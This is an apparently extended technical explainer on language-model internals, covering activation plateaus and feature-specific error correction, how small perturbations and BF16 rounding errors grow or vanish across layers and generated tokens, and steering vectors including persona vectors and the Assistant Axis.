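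The plateaus are wide compared with natural differences between texts. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments, activations had a typical length of about 56, and the activations of two unrelated texts were about 40 apart. When they pushed one activation towards another, the steepest rise came after a distance of about 21, roughly halfway.

### Stable regions between two texts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's output changes between two real activations. They took activations A and B after the first layer, replaced A with A + t(B − A), and increased t from 0 to 1 in small steps. For two prompts ending "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's, changed sharply near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. They call the parts where the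 output barely changes stable regions.

The jump was absent in untrained models and became sharper with training. It was also sharper in larger models, in two families of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. A two-dimensional slice through OLMo-7B's activations showed smooth gradients before training and distinct regions with narrow borders afterwards. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

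They interpret the regions as distinctions of meaning, because prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight curve with no jump. But the regions may depend more on the predicted next word than on meaning. "She picked up the phone to call her" and "to call him" describe similar events, but the curve between them jumped, and the model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. The straight curves are also weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because each curve is divided by its own total change and so shows the shape of the response but not its size.

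Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched sign, but the output usually jumped only once, so a stable region is not simply an area where the network is linear.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. The plateaus disappeared when they fixed the output of every feed-forward block at its average over the interpolation, but changed little when they fixed the attention outputs. The feed-forward blocks' Jacobians were also small on the plateaus and large at the borders. The feed-forward result is partly expected, because removing a major source of nonlinearity would straighten most curves. The attention result is more informative, because attention is also nonlinear and could have produced plateaus.

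### Some directions are much more sensitive

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. They later became less confident in this result, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and their random directions may not have matched that variation closely enough. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline. Earlier work had found that the errors sparse autoencoders make when they rebuild an activation disturb the output unusually strongly, but with the new baseline this effect no longer looked unusual.

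In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments, the steepest rise came at a distance of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random vectors with matched mean and covariance. This difference is modest, but both kinds of target mix many features, and responses to more specific directions vary much more. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the most responsive direction they tested was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, measured by KL divergence.

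A network can respond more strongly to some directions than to others without treating features specially, because even a linear network does so if its Jacobian has unequal singular values. Theories of computation in superposition predict more specifically that a network should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

### Why superposition needs error correction

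Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, estimate that the typical interference in a feature's reading is √(k/d) when k features of strength 1 are active in d dimensions. With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16. That is small compared with an active feature's strength of 1, but the largest false reading among a million inactive features would be about 0.75.

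Li and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions a single layer needs to compute correctly, for every pair of features, whether both are present. For a million features with 100 active, their formulas give roughly 20,000 to 30,000 dimensions, depending on how the layer sets its thresholds and how strictly one counts errors. The formulas assume randomly chosen feature directions and become exact only for very large networks. Real models have fewer dimensions than this, but they don't need to compute every pair.

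Errors can also accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer doubled an error of 0.01, it would exceed the strength of a real feature after seven layers. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that this accumulation limited an earlier construction to a single layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, solved the problem by alternating layers that compute new features from pairs of old ones with layers that reduce the interference before the next computation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the correction works for up to about d^1.5 features in d dimensions (262,000 features when d is 4,096), as long as only a few are active at once.

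A simple correction would treat any reading below 0.5 as zero. A push of length 0.6 along one inactive feature would exceed this threshold and change the output. If the same push were split evenly between two perpendicular inactive features, it would add only 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, to each, and the network would remove both. Such a network should therefore have plateaus, and a push along a single feature direction should leave them sooner than a push along a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

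### The test with pairs of directions

To test the prediction, they perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. They compared six types of direction, three of which are candidates for features:

- **Contrastive directions** are average differences between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
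- **Sparse-autoencoder directions** are the 33 that were most active on a sample of web text.
- **MELBO directions** come from a search for the directions that change a later layer most, without any labels.

The other three types are controls. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Random directions have no relation to the model's activations. Random-difference directions are built like contrastive ones but from unrelated texts. They are the strictest control because they reflect how activations naturally vary but not a shared concept.

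For each pair of directions, the researchers rotated activations towards the first, the second and a range of mixtures. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold, set at half the maximum response along the less responsive direction of the pair. If the angles for the two pure directions are α₁ and α₂, the model for a mixture is

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

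where φ sets the proportions of the mixture and α is its plateau-breaking angle. This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is a circle at p = 2 (after dividing by the angles for the pure directions) and approaches a square as p grows. The researchers fitted p to the measured angles.

Suppose a push of length 1 is just enough to break the plateau along either direction alone. A push of length s split evenly between them has a component of s/√2 along each. It breaks the plateau when 2(s/√2)^p = 1, which gives

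s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2, s is 1, so the mixture works as well as either direction alone. To work as well at higher p, the mixture has to be longer, by 4.6% at p = 2.3 and 12% at p = 3. As p becomes very large, the extra length approaches 41%, and only the larger of the two components matters.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the median p for each type of direction.

| Direction type | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra length for an even mixture |
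|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal component | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The value of p is above 2 for all three types of candidate feature and close to 2 for the controls. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, p was also above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of response. The median was between 2.11 and 2.50 in every variation. The comparison across models covers only contrastive directions, so the evidence that controls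 stay near 2 comes mainly from Gemma.

At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic function of the push. Such a function has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the layer has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of overlapping features. A value of p above 2 removes this limit, but it doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

The effect is also small. A mixture of two contrastive directions needs a push only about 5% longer, whereas responsiveness varies up to 70-fold between single directions. The fitted curves typically miss the measured points by 1% or 2%, so the result depends on averaging over many pairs. The MELBO evidence is the weakest of the three because its interval almost reaches 2. A search for the strongest response may also favour directions whose mixtures respond less, whether or not they are features.

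The quantity p describes the shape of the boundary where the response passes a threshold. That boundary would exist even if the response rose steadily from the start, so p does not measure how flat a plateau is. This may explain how a Gemma model can show the effect even though Janiak and colleagues did not find their usual stable regions in Gemma.

### What the toy model adds

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a small network whose features they knew. The network's task is to remove random noise from an input with two active features. It has 1,024 neurons and, depending on the version, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them.

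Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features had a p of 2.3 to 2.6. Contrastive directions in language models could therefore have a p of 2.3 because they only roughly match the real features, which would have a higher p.

This supports using the method to detect error correction, but not the claim that ordinary training produces it. The toy network's weights are random, and the researchers tuned only two scaling factors and the share of nonzero weights. Its activation function is the cube of tanh, which shrinks small inputs far more than large ones, so noise suppression is largely built in. A network trained by gradient descent, with a standard activation function and known features, would be a better test of that claim.

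A different explanation for language models is that real activations lie near a curved surface and later layers push stray activations back towards it. Contrastive directions point from one group of real activations to another, but a mixture may point to a combination that rarely occurs, such as text that is half Arabic and half Haskell. The model might resist the mixture because it is unfamiliar, without correcting individual features. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain the result for the wealth and gender pair, which had a p of 2.40, because texts about poor women are not rare.

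One reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that plateaus and sensitive directions would appear even without superposition. A model that predicts text well shouldn't change its output for every small variation, and a model that reads information along particular directions will respond more to changes along them. Heimersheim replied that the results still require some form of error correction, but agreed that it need not come from superposition. The finding that p is above 2 partly answers the objection, since purely linear reading along fixed directions would give 2. But a model without superposition could also give a value above 2 if it applied a threshold to each feature.

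### Natural and synthetic activations

Another way to look for error correction is to compare artificial activations with real ones. If a model's activations were just sums of independent features, sums of sparse-autoencoder features in realistic amounts should behave like real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues built such sums for GPT-2 in several ways. The most careful version matched how often each feature is normally active and how much it overlaps with the strongest feature.

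Pushing a real activation towards these synthetic ones had nearly the same effect as pushing it towards another real one. The steepest rise came at a distance of about 22, compared with 21 for real targets. But this match was partly due to how far away the targets were. When the experimenters measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target, activations built from randomly chosen features matched the real ones slightly better than the carefully built ones did.

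The synthetic activations also did poorly as starting points. The plateaus around the careful version were about as narrow as those around random vectors, and the plateaus around a simpler version were even narrower. Either the model depends on relationships between features that these sums leave out, or the autoencoder's features are not quite the ones the model uses.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, made a similar comparison without an autoencoder in newer models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They created some synthetic activations by shuffling each coordinate among real activations, and others by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. They rotated each activation through a full circle and measured how a block of layers changed the activation's length and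 how fast the output moved.

Natural activations usually grow slightly as they pass through the layers. The synthetic ones often shrank at first, but in later layers their growth became closer to that of natural activations. At the best layer in each model, ranking by this growth alone gave the correct order for a randomly chosen pair of one natural and one normally distributed activation 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

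The researchers interpret the return to normal growth as error correction, but a network could turn an unnatural activation into a typical one without recovering the information it was supposed to carry. One could test for this stricter kind of correction, recovering the information, by damaging an activation from a known text and checking whether later layers restore that text's features.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that between two natural activations, the output usually changed quickly in a narrow zone and more slowly in a zone, or basin, around each activation. The quick change resembles the jump between stable regions. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared a single basin. Different languages had separate basins, as did refusing and complying with a request. The researchers use these basins to explain how steering vectors work.

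Finlayson and colleagues' results don't fully agree with those from GPT-2. In GPT-2, plateaus were wider around real activations than around random vectors with matching statistics, but in the newer models the speed at the activation itself did not distinguish real from synthetic ones. Both results could be right, because the methods differ. The GPT-2 experiments measured how far an activation could move before the final layer changed by a set amount, while Finlayson and colleagues measured the speed at one point over a few layers, in some experiments with the preceding text removed. Running both measurements on the newer models would show whether plateau width distinguishes real activations there too.

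### When a sensitive direction is a feature

Finding a direction that predicts a concept doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights contains, for every pair of input features, a direction that indicates whether both are present, as long as few features are active at once. A classifier trained on the activations could find all these directions even if no later layer used any of them.

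Sensitivity is better evidence because it shows that later layers respond to the direction. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p in preliminary experiments, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Readable output after a large push is not sufficient either, because the push may take the model to a state that no text produces.

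A more convincing test would start with texts in which the direction is already active and reduce it within its natural range. This would keep the model closer to states that real text produces than adding something new would. If a direction represents gender, weakening it after "She ran home because" should make "she" less likely as the next word but have little effect on verb tense. The same change along slightly rotated directions, or along random ones with matched variation, should have a weaker or less specific effect.

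Even this would show only that the model uses the direction, not that it corrects errors along it. Testing for error correction would require adding a small error along the direction and checking whether the next few layers remove it.

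## How a small difference grows or dies across layers and generated words

A small change to a language model's input passes through every layer before it reaches the output. If it changes a generated word, that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the text. A difference can therefore grow or shrink from layer to layer within one run of the network and from word to word during generation.

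### From layer to layer

For a small enough change, each layer multiplies the perturbation by its own Jacobian, so the Jacobian of the whole network is a product:

J = J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁

If every layer stretched the perturbation by 10%, 80 layers would multiply it by 1.1^80, or about 2,000. Shrinking it by 10% per layer would leave about 0.02% of it.

In real networks, gain varies from layer to layer. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports the largest gain of each layer's residual block in two 24-layer models. In GPT-2 Medium, the averages were between 1.06 and 1.47 in layers 4 to 11, fell below 1 in layers 14 to 20, and were much higher in the first and last layers. In Pythia-410M, they were between 1.05 and 1.53 in layers 6 to 12 and between 2.0 and 12.3 in the layers after that.

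Multiplying these largest gains together can overstate the growth, because one layer may stretch a perturbation in a direction that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer has the Jacobian diag(10, 0.1) and the second has diag(0.1, 10). Each can stretch a perturbation tenfold, but together they leave every perturbation unchanged.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found a milder version of this in small Pythia models. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, training raised the typical layer's largest gain from about 1.8 to 8.8, measured relative to the growth of the activation itself. The largest gain of the whole network rose only from about 220 to about 1,000. If the most sensitive directions of successive layers had lined up perfectly, that gain would have exceeded 10^13. They may fail to line up partly because layers rotate perturbations as well as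 stretch them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports evidence of this rotation: about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobians come in complex pairs.

### What each part of a layer does

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured the parts of a layer separately in a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights.

The feed-forward block amplifies perturbations. Its largest gain was above 1 in every layer, and its average squared gain for a random direction was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both gains rose towards the end of the network.

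A perturbation affects attention's output by changing both the vectors being mixed and the proportions in which they are mixed. If the proportions stay fixed, attention only averages vectors, so any growth at a single position has to come from the fixed matrices applied to them. The change in proportions is nonlinear and can add further growth. Over the whole text, attention's largest gain was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the text's length. Some of that growth may just be copying. If attention copies one altered vector to 100 later positions, the norm of the total change is ten times larger, even though the change is no larger at any one position.

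Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters attention or the feed-forward block. Leaving out learned scaling factors, its Jacobian is

(1/s) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where s is the root-mean-square size of the entries of x. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the perturbation that points along x, because making a vector longer has no effect once it has been rescaled. Dividing by s shrinks the rest whenever s is above 1. Since activations usually get longer with depth, this shrinking is stronger in later layers.

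The residual connection adds each block's output to its input, so a perturbation in the input carries through, and the change this causes in the block's output is added to it. If that change is half as long as the input perturbation, the total is 1.5 times the perturbation's length when the two point the same way, 1.12 times when they are perpendicular, and half when they point in opposite directions.

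To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues slightly changed one token's vector and followed the difference through the network. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last few. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. They found similar results in a second model with 3.8 billion weights, and neither model showed the steady compounding of the 1.1 example.

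More layers don't necessarily make a model more sensitive. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, compared the growth of a perturbation with that of the residual stream carrying it. The two grew at nearly the same rate in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the stream grew much faster, so the perturbation became a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

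### From one word to the next

Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. Suppose tokens A and B share all the probability, and A's log-probability is 0.02 higher, so A has 50.5% and B has 49.5%. If a perturbation shifts the difference by 0.03 in B's favour, A falls to 49.75%, B rises to 50.25%, and the program picks B. The probabilities have moved by only 0.75 percentage points, but the next input now contains a different token. If A's log-probability had started 2 higher than B's, the same shift would have lowered A's probability from 88.1% to 87.8%, and the program would still have picked A.

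With random sampling, the effect is less abrupt. If both runs used the same random number, they would pick different tokens 0.75% of the time in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

Jaca and colleagues observed this kind of sudden separation when they made tiny changes to the prompt's embeddings and compared pairs of greedy runs. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the difference between the hidden states sometimes shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, they separated quickly.

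They also limited how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows they never did, because the altered prompt fell outside the window while the generated words were still identical. With long windows they did diverge, but later than with very short ones. So attention has to carry the difference forward until the model reaches a token where the top candidates are nearly tied.

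Generation can also suppress differences. Farid ran GPT-2 small with greedy decoding on 40 prompts, and 37 of the texts ended in a repeating loop within 320 tokens. For each cycle of a loop, Farid measured the chosen token's smallest lead over the runner-up. The median of these smallest leads rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth, so a shift of 0.03 becomes less likely to change the text as the loop continues.

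### Rounding errors

Two runs with the same prompt and settings can differ because computers round numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 gives about 1.0078 if the program adds the two small numbers first, but 1 if it adds them to the 1 separately. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together.

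Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect by running prompts 50 times alongside other prompts. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a token's probability varied noticeably only when it was between about 0.2 and 0.8. Softmax explains this, because with two candidate tokens, a small shift s in the difference between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)s. A shift of 0.03 changes a probability of 50% by 0.75 percentage points, one of 80% by 0.48 and one of 99% by 0.03. The variation was about the same in Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion weights, which is further evidence that errors don't simply compound with depth.

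*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reversal between two runs. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, both had about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly ahead. These probabilities fit logits rounded to multiples of 0.125, the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step was apparently enough to erase the clear lead of "know".

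Yuan and colleagues also tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation across these combinations was 9 percentage points for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. Both standard deviations fell to zero in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. On a test with 500 questions, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was 1 point.

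Whether a small error changes the chosen token depends more on how close the top two logits are than on how much error builds up inside the network. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, a slightly more precise 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy texts differed between the two formats, depending on the model and task. In one 22-layer model, the gap between the top two logits distinguished the steps where the token changed from the steps where it stayed the same, but the error accumulated over the layers did not. In 30 of 59 diverging texts, that gap was exactly zero in BF16. The typical shift in a logit was about 0.026, so the 0.03 in the worked example is realistic.

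However, different text often leads to the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but running the code gave the same outcome 97.6% of the time.

### Three regimes of numerical error

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied rounding within a single run of the network. They changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B by different amounts, calculated in FP32, and recorded the final hidden state. They describe three regimes:

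- **Stable:** below roughly 10⁻¹⁰, the computer rounds the change away and the output is identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** just above that size, rounding errors dominate. The output stays constant over many small steps and then jumps, and the size of the response hardly depends on the direction of the change.
- **Signal-dominated:** for larger changes, such as 0.1, the response follows the Jacobian, and directions with larger singular values produce larger responses.

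Dividing a jump in the output by a tiny change in the input gives apparent gains of more than a million, but the jumps themselves are small. On the test prompts, the final hidden state typically moved by 0.015 or less and the top token's average lead stayed above 0.5 logits, so rounding at this scale would not have changed the next word.

When Islam and colleagues constructed a near tie between tokens, a tiny change did alter the chosen word. They shifted the embeddings in two directions by up to 10⁻⁸ and recorded the highest-scoring token at each point on a grid. That token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points, whereas a straight boundary would have produced differences between less than 1%.

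Averaging removes most of this irregularity. For one direction, averaging over 100 runs with tiny added noise lowered the apparent gain from over 900 to about 600, close to the true singular value of 615. The network's underlying function is therefore much smoother than it appears from a single computation.

### Is it chaos?

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby states of a system separate. Two states that start a small distance d₀ apart are about d₀e^(λn) apart after n steps, where λ is the exponent. If each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, λ ≈ 0.095, and if each step multiplies it by 0.9, λ ≈ −0.105. In a system whose states stay within bounds, a positive exponent that persists is the usual sign of chaos.

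The strict definition involves infinitely many steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Farid therefore uses a finite-time exponent, which takes the logarithm of the whole network's largest gain and divides the result by the number of layers. This exponent is positive whenever that gain is above 1, so it describes sensitivity but can't establish chaos.

Generation can continue for much longer, but text is discrete, so a fixed context window allows only finitely many contexts. Greedy decoding must therefore eventually repeat itself, which a truly chaotic system never does. Strictly speaking, this rules out chaos, but the same argument would rule it out in a computer simulation of the weather, which also has finitely many states. The model that Jaca and colleagues tested has about 10^16,000 possible contexts, so we can infer little about texts of ordinary length from the fact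 that it must eventually repeat.

A better objection to calling this chaos is that the measured differences don't grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues found that the differences stay small until the first different token and then jump. Exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, and the researchers could not get a robust overall exponent. They still interpret the behaviour as chaotic, partly because the hidden states trace patterns like those of known chaotic systems. Their results show strong sensitivity to initial conditions, but chaos in the strict sense requires more than that.

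The term is better justified for another kind of generation that Jones studied, in which the program feeds back the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of a single chosen token. The state can then change by arbitrarily small amounts. Jones found positive exponents in models with up to 72 billion weights. The exponents depended on the steering vector and on the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. In the smallest model, changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

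As the temperature approaches zero, this system becomes greedy decoding with a one-token window, and every sequence eventually repeats. On school mathematics problems, changing the batch layout altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the averaged embeddings, but only 2.3% with ordinary greedy decoding.

### Immediate and later effects

Because generated text feeds back into the model, a perturbation's first effect can be a poor guide to its eventual effect. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, tested this with repetition in Llama-3.1-70B. They defined a direction as the difference between the average hidden states of the most and least repetitive texts, and used the position along it as a hidden coordinate. They pushed the hidden state along this direction, or along one of four perpendicular ones, throughout generation.

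Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature, the change in repetition correlated strongly with the later change in the coordinate (0.842) but only weakly with the immediate change (0.199). The experiment's design partly explains the weak correlation, because a push in a perpendicular direction barely moves the coordinate at first. The strong correlation with the later change is also unsurprising, since the researchers chose the coordinate to distinguish repetitive text and measured it while the model was writing such text.

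The direction does affect behaviour, though. The strongest push along it raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by about 25 percentage points at a temperature of 1. A perturbation can also change the coordinate later even if it hardly changes it at first, as the perpendicular pushes show.

### Plateaus, paraphrases and rounding errors

Three findings seem to conflict. Activation plateaus absorb large random changes, the hidden states of paraphrases move apart, and tiny rounding errors sometimes change a whole text. But the experiments behind them differ in almost every respect:

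| | Plateaus | Paraphrases | Rounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to about 68% of the activation's length | One or more different words | Up to about 0.4% of each number in BF16 |
| Direction | Random | Set by the wording | Mostly unrelated to meaning |
| Starting point | One early layer, usually at the last token | The input, often at several positions | Every calculation, including the final logits |
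| Measure | Output or late activations in one run of the network | Distance between hidden states | Generated text |

The findings on plateaus and rounding errors conflict mostly because they use different measures. On a plateau, the output still changes slightly. In the worked example, the KL divergence is only about 0.0001, so a plot of it would look flat even though greedy decoding produces a different word. The plateau experiments stop after one run of the network, so they can't detect what happens to the text afterwards.

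The flat regions in Islam and colleagues' stable regime come only from rounding and are far narrower than activation plateaus, so they are a different phenomenon.

Paraphrasing differs from a plateau experiment mainly in the direction of the change and where it starts. A different word changes the input in a direction the model has learned to use, and attention then carries the change to the last token. In a plateau experiment, the experimenter alters one position, and later layers can still use the original text at all the others, which may be one reason plateaus are so wide. Paraphrases can also lead to the same answer even when their hidden states are far apart.

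To test this account, one could move an activation within its plateau and let the model generate a long text. The text should diverge from the original mainly where the top two tokens are nearly tied, and it should take longer to diverge when the top token is usually far more likely than the second.

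## Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations

Most of the experiments on hidden layers so far changed activations to see how a network responds. Steering uses the same kind of change to push a model's behaviour towards a chosen tone, trait or concept. Adding one vector can make a model's answers on many unrelated topics more cheerful, but it can also make some answers less cheerful and damage its writing.

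### Building a steering vector

The standard method, difference of means, has five steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait, such as cheerful and gloomy answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on every text and record its activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Average the activations in each set and subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. Choose a strength α and the token positions to change.
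5. When the model answers a new prompt, replace the activation h at that layer and those positions with h + αv, and let the remaining layers run.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which track cheerfulness and informality. Three cheerful texts give (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), with a mean of (4, 2). Three gloomy texts give (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (3, 1). If a new prompt has the activation (1, 4), adding αv moves it to (2.5, 4.5) when α = 0.5 and to (4, 5) when α = 1. The answer becomes more informal as well as more cheerful, because the cheerful examples happened to be slightly more informal and a steering vector includes every consistent difference between the two sets, intended or not.

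The second set of texts doesn't have to show the opposite trait. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) compared 500 texts that showed a trait with either 500 that showed its opposite or 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

### The linear representation hypothesis

For any single prompt, there is almost certainly some vector that makes the answer more cheerful when added to the activation. If g is the gradient of a cheerfulness score with respect to the activation, adding αv for a small positive α changes the score by about α g·v, so any v that points partly along g will work. It is more surprising that one vector works on many prompts, because this requires g to point in a similar direction for most of them.

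The linear representation hypothesis offers a reason why steering works. It holds that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space, and that the distance along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. Later layers could then use the direction for cheerfulness in the same way whatever the topic. The residual stream carries the added vector to all those layers, so a single addition can affect word choice, tone and content together.

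The idea goes back to word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) cites later work that found directions for truthfulness and sentiment inside language models.

Some of the evidence comes from linear classifiers that can detect a concept in a model's activations. This evidence is weak because, as Hänni and colleagues' proof implies, classifiers can also find informative directions in layers with random weights. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) trained such classifiers to tell whether an engineering sketch had too few, enough or too many geometric constraints. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing gives about 0.33, the classifiers scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the activations of trained language models and 0.68 to 0.69 on those of untrained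 copies.

Steering is better evidence because it changes what the model does. However, the average effect can be positive even if g points in quite different directions for different prompts. Braun argues that many behaviours have no single direction, and that adding one fixed vector is too simple to control them reliably.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, automated the procedure for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It produces a persona vector, which is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Developers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations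 lie along its vector. Later researchers built ten vectors, one for each pole of the Big Five personality dimensions, and showed that adding vectors together can combine traits.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from traits to whole characters. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role they generated 1,200 answers, kept those in character and averaged the model's activations at a middle layer. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The roles fell in much the same order in all three models along the direction that accounted for the most variation. Professional roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, close to the model's default assistant character, and fantastical roles such as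 bard and ghost were at the other.

The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across all the roles it was told to play. Steering a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to identify completely with a role. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Even stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

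These results suggest why one direction can affect so many behaviours. In human writing, certain traits tend to occur together. For example, text that sounds like a consultant's is also likely to be calm, methodical and polite. A model trained to predict such text could represent these traits as one quantity. Experiments on versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained as assistants support this explanation. When steered towards the assistant end of the axis, these models more often described their job as that of a supportive professional, such as a therapist, and less often mentioned a spiritual purpose.

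Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character, with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position along it. If τ is 2, the formula adds 1.5v to an activation at 0.5 and leaves an activation at 3 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

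### How the effect depends on strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed strength in a simplified model, in which only a matrix and softmax follow the steered activation. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the trait minus its average after contexts without it. Steering then changes the probability p(z) to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Suppose a model is choosing among three words:

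| Strength α | "fine" (M = 0) | "good" (M = 1) | "wonderful" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 11% | 88% |
| 8 | About 0% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

As the push gets stronger, the probability of "wonderful" follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then roughly linearly, then levelling off. "Good" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifts to the most extreme word. With a very strong push, the model puts almost all the probability on a single word. The slow start comes from softmax alone, so it is not evidence of an activation plateau.

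In the same simplified model, the damage to general prediction grows with α² when steering is weak. Halving a small α therefore halves the effect on the trait but reduces the damage to a quarter.

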